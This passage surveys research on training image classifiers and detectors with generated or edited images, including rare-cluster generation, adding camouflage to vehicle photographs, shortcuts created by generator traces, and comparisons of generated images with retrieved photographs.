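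Without the feature-matching stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%. That is below the 91.6% listed for group DRO with no generated images, although other training details may differ. The drop fits the earlier evidence that a penalty on pairs can help when the originals stay in the training set.

### Generating rare cases without naming the spurious feature

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) removes the need for background labels. It uses CLIP to convert the training images into features, then divides each class into clusters of similar images. The method assumes that a conspicuous spurious feature, such as water, will influence the clusters even though it is unlabelled.

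The researchers assign each cluster a new word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, on prompts that combine the class name with that word. They then generate images from clusters chosen with probability inversely proportional to their size, so a cluster of 25 images is 40 times as likely to be chosen as one of 1,000. On Waterbirds, two clusters of 25 images contained birds on the unusual background. The researchers add as many generated images as there are originals, train with ERM, and then retrain the last layer on a separate generated set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters.

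They tested each part on Waterbirds, MetaShift and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The fourth row is for a model trained on the original images, with its last layer retrained on generated ones, using the best of three set sizes.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
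|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With untargeted generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With targeted generated images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Prompting the generator only with "a photo of" each class did not reliably help. Targeting rare clusters did better on all three datasets, but this comparison used a single random seed, and ERM's score on Waterbirds varies by about four points between runs. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came from retraining the last layer on balanced images.

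Luo and colleagues also retrained the last layer on real images balanced by group. This gave 89.7% on Waterbirds and 62.8% on CelebA, where it was well below the result from the generated set. But they used a single random subsample of the real images. The standard procedure repeats the subsampling and reaches 88.3% on CelebA, so their result does not show that generated images are better than real ones for this purpose. A useful further test would balance real training images across the same clusters.

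### Adding camouflage to photographs of vehicles

In some cases the missing environment changes the appearance of the object itself. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used two image editors, Qwen and Flux, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, to the training photographs. As a control, they covered parts of the photographs with black bars.

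The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector classifies vehicles correctly and locates them accurately. A quarter of the training images were altered, the share that worked best.

| Altered images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
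| Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Qwen's edits raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles by 13.1 points. Black bars alone raised it by 5.8, so a good part of the gain probably came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Realistic foliage raised the score much more than the bars did, which supports simulating the specific condition.

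Both editors lacked the knowledge to imitate multi-spectral camouflage well, and training on their poor imitations lowered the average score. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each made up of a real photograph of a camouflaged vehicle and a copy from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. This raised the score to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half the training images were altered. As the formal argument predicts, the missing information had to come from real photographs.

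### Edits that damage the object

A generative image editor can change the features that determine the label. When Stein and colleagues requested netting, some outputs had an enlarged gun barrel and others had no barrel. Six of the seven vehicle types in the camouflage test have similar barrels, turrets and tracks, so changing the barrel can remove the detail that tells them apart. The researchers also discarded images with invented vehicles, merged objects, unfinished areas or physically impossible camouflage.

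Automatic checks can miss such errors. In Alavi's bird experiments, a 5% share of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy by 30 points. Pasting the original object back avoids most of this risk, but doesn't work when the edit is meant to change the object.

For robots and cars, the label is often a position or an action, so small errors matter more. If an edit to a kitchen scene moves a cup by three centimetres, the recorded arm movement no longer reaches it. An edit that adds rain to a driving video must keep the lane markings and other vehicles in the right place in every frame. Developers need to test the resulting system on a real robot or road, because generated test scenes could contain the same errors as the training scenes.

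### Traces of the generator as a new shortcut

Generated images often contain slight irregularities in texture or at edges. These become a spurious feature if they are more common in one class than another. Suppose a developer balances Waterbirds by adding 3,442 generated images of waterbirds on land to the 56 real ones, to match the 3,498 landbirds on land. Among the training images with a land background, 98% of the waterbirds are now generated and none of the landbirds are. A classifier can learn to recognise waterbirds on land by the irregularities, which real images of them do not have.

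Editing every class in the same way prevents the traces of editing from predicting the label. However, the classifier can still use the background in unedited images, as it can when pasted birds have visible edges.

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, propose a remedy that uses a record of which pixels the editor changed. They compare each edited image x̃ with its original and make a mask M, which is 1 where the image stayed about the same and 0 where it changed. They then add this penalty to the training loss:

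‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_y(x̃)‖²

The gradient ∇f_y(x̃) measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the model's score for the correct class y. Multiplying it by 1 − M keeps only the gradient at the edited pixels, so the penalty discourages the model from using those pixels.

The researchers applied the penalty to images from ALIA, an earlier editing method. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 62.2% with the original images, 71.4% with ALIA's edits, and 80.7% with both the edits and the penalty. On iWildCam, the scores were 75.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. The method still worked with rough masks, as enlarging or shrinking the preserved area by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

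The penalty discourages the model from using any part of the edited background, including the scenery, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from ignoring the generator's traces. The penalty could also discourage the model from using habitat where it is a useful cue.

Testing on generated images can hide reliance on such traces. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier deliberately trained with correct labels on generated images and wrong labels on real ones. It performed poorly on real images, which tests on generated images alone would not have revealed. Classifiers trained normally did not do so badly, since their errors on the two kinds of image were correlated, but the experiment shows why validation needs real data.

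Adding a few real images to a synthetic training set may also help. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe studies in which this substantially improved object detectors, and suggest that the real images may correct shortcuts the detectors learn from traces the generator leaves in its images.

### Too little variety in specialised fields

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested seven generation methods on photographs of simulated injuries. The dataset had 362 images of 211 people and manikins, and the five tasks included recognising severe bleeding. They expanded each class to 2,000 training images with either a generator or AugMix, and no generator consistently beat AugMix.

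The generated images had three problems. Some generators nearly copied their training images. Others produced images far from the real ones, including some with impossible anatomy. Finally, some images showed simple, typical injuries, a problem that was harder to see because the images looked plausible. Classifiers trained on real images with AugMix had 11% to 45% higher recall on hand-picked generated images than on matched real ones, so the generated images added few difficult cases.

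The detailed results favour editing real photographs more than the overall conclusion suggests. In the experiments that trained a whole ResNet-50, the three methods that started from a real photograph beat AugMix by an average of 3.8 to 6.7 points over the five tasks. The four that generated images from scratch were worse than AugMix by 2.2 to 13.7 points. The differences varied greatly by task, and each task had only one small validation set, so the ranking is uncertain.

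The same comparison on photographs of welds started from 500 real images per class. AugMix reached 80.5% average recall and the best generator 77.8%. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class reached 77.5%, so generating images worked about as well as collecting more photographs. AugMix did better than both, and it takes much less compute than generating images.

Generated images can also skew towards the typical outside specialised fields. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a real image as typical if it is the nearest neighbour of another image in its class. Generated images resembled typical images more than atypical ones, and classifiers did worse on the atypical ones. Classifiers improved, with no change to the generator, when the generated images used to train them were selected to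 be both close to real ones and less typical.

Selection also helped in one specialised field. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) starts from a tenth of the real training photographs and adds three times as many generated ones, after a human check and a selection step. The added images improved defect recognition with every classifier tested. Generated images can therefore help when ordinary training images are scarce, but this result does not concern a new environment.

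### Whether implausible scenes do harm

Generative models can produce implausible images, such as a terrier on an oil rig. Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, tested whether developers should exclude such images from training data. They edited photographs of pets, aircraft and cars in plausible and implausible ways, changing the background or the object's colour or texture. They then fine-tuned CLIP on real and edited images together. Fine-tuning on real images alone gave an average accuracy of 90.8%.

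| Edit | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Colour | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Texture | 90.7% | 90.6% |

New backgrounds helped, but new colours and textures did not, probably because an object's own appearance helps to identify it. Whether the edits were plausible hardly mattered. But when CLIP trained only on edited images, its accuracy on cars was 87.7% with implausible textures and 90.9% with plausible ones, compared with 92.6% when it trained on real photographs.

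On Waterbirds, implausible backgrounds gained 8.8 points over real images alone, slightly more than the 7.2 points gained with plausible ones. Plausible backgrounds may have helped less because they preserve some of the link between bird and habitat. However, human reviewers disagreed with about 8% of the "plausible" labels and 16% of the "implausible" ones.

These results do not contradict the advice to preserve useful habitats, because the background says little about which model of car a photograph shows.

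### Generated images against retrieved photographs

Stable Diffusion was trained on a large collection of web images. Instead of generating images with the model, a developer could search that collection for suitable photographs and train on them directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compares the two approaches and finds that the retrieved photographs work better.

To find out why, the researchers passed retrieved photographs partway through the generator, which added its typical flaws but kept much of the content. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on a task of telling types of aircraft apart. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall significantly until the processing was fairly strong, at 0.5 on their scale.

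At that strength, the aircraft images had obvious flaws but still showed details such as the correct arrangement of engines, and they were still much better for training than fully generated images. The flaws the generator introduces therefore explain only part of the gap, and incorrect or missing content explains another part.

The camouflage experiment lacks the kind of comparison that retrieval provides. Stein and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 75 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles but never trained the detector on them, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning a generator on those photographs helps the detector more than training it on them directly.

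Some evidence suggests that generated images can improve a model that is already pretrained. In the plausibility study, editing image backgrounds raised CLIP's average accuracy by 1.6 points, even though CLIP had been pretrained on a huge number of web images. But the test photographs of pets, aircraft and cars came from the same datasets as the training images, and pasting objects onto retrieved backgrounds might have worked as well.

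A stronger test would start from one pretrained network, preferably trained on the same images as the generator, and fine-tune copies of it on:

- the real training images alone
- the same images plus photographs retrieved with the generator's prompts
- the same images plus training objects pasted onto retrieved backgrounds
- the same images plus generated or edited ones

To compare generation with retrieval and pasting, researchers would keep the number of added images and the amount of tuning equal, check the labels of every set, and test on real photographs from environments absent from the original training images. Generation would have to beat both alternatives to show that it adds something they don't. It is most likely to do so with combinations that are rare on the web, such as a particular vehicle under a particular kind of camouflage. The generator's training data may include the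 vehicle and the camouflage separately, while a search finds few photographs of the two together.
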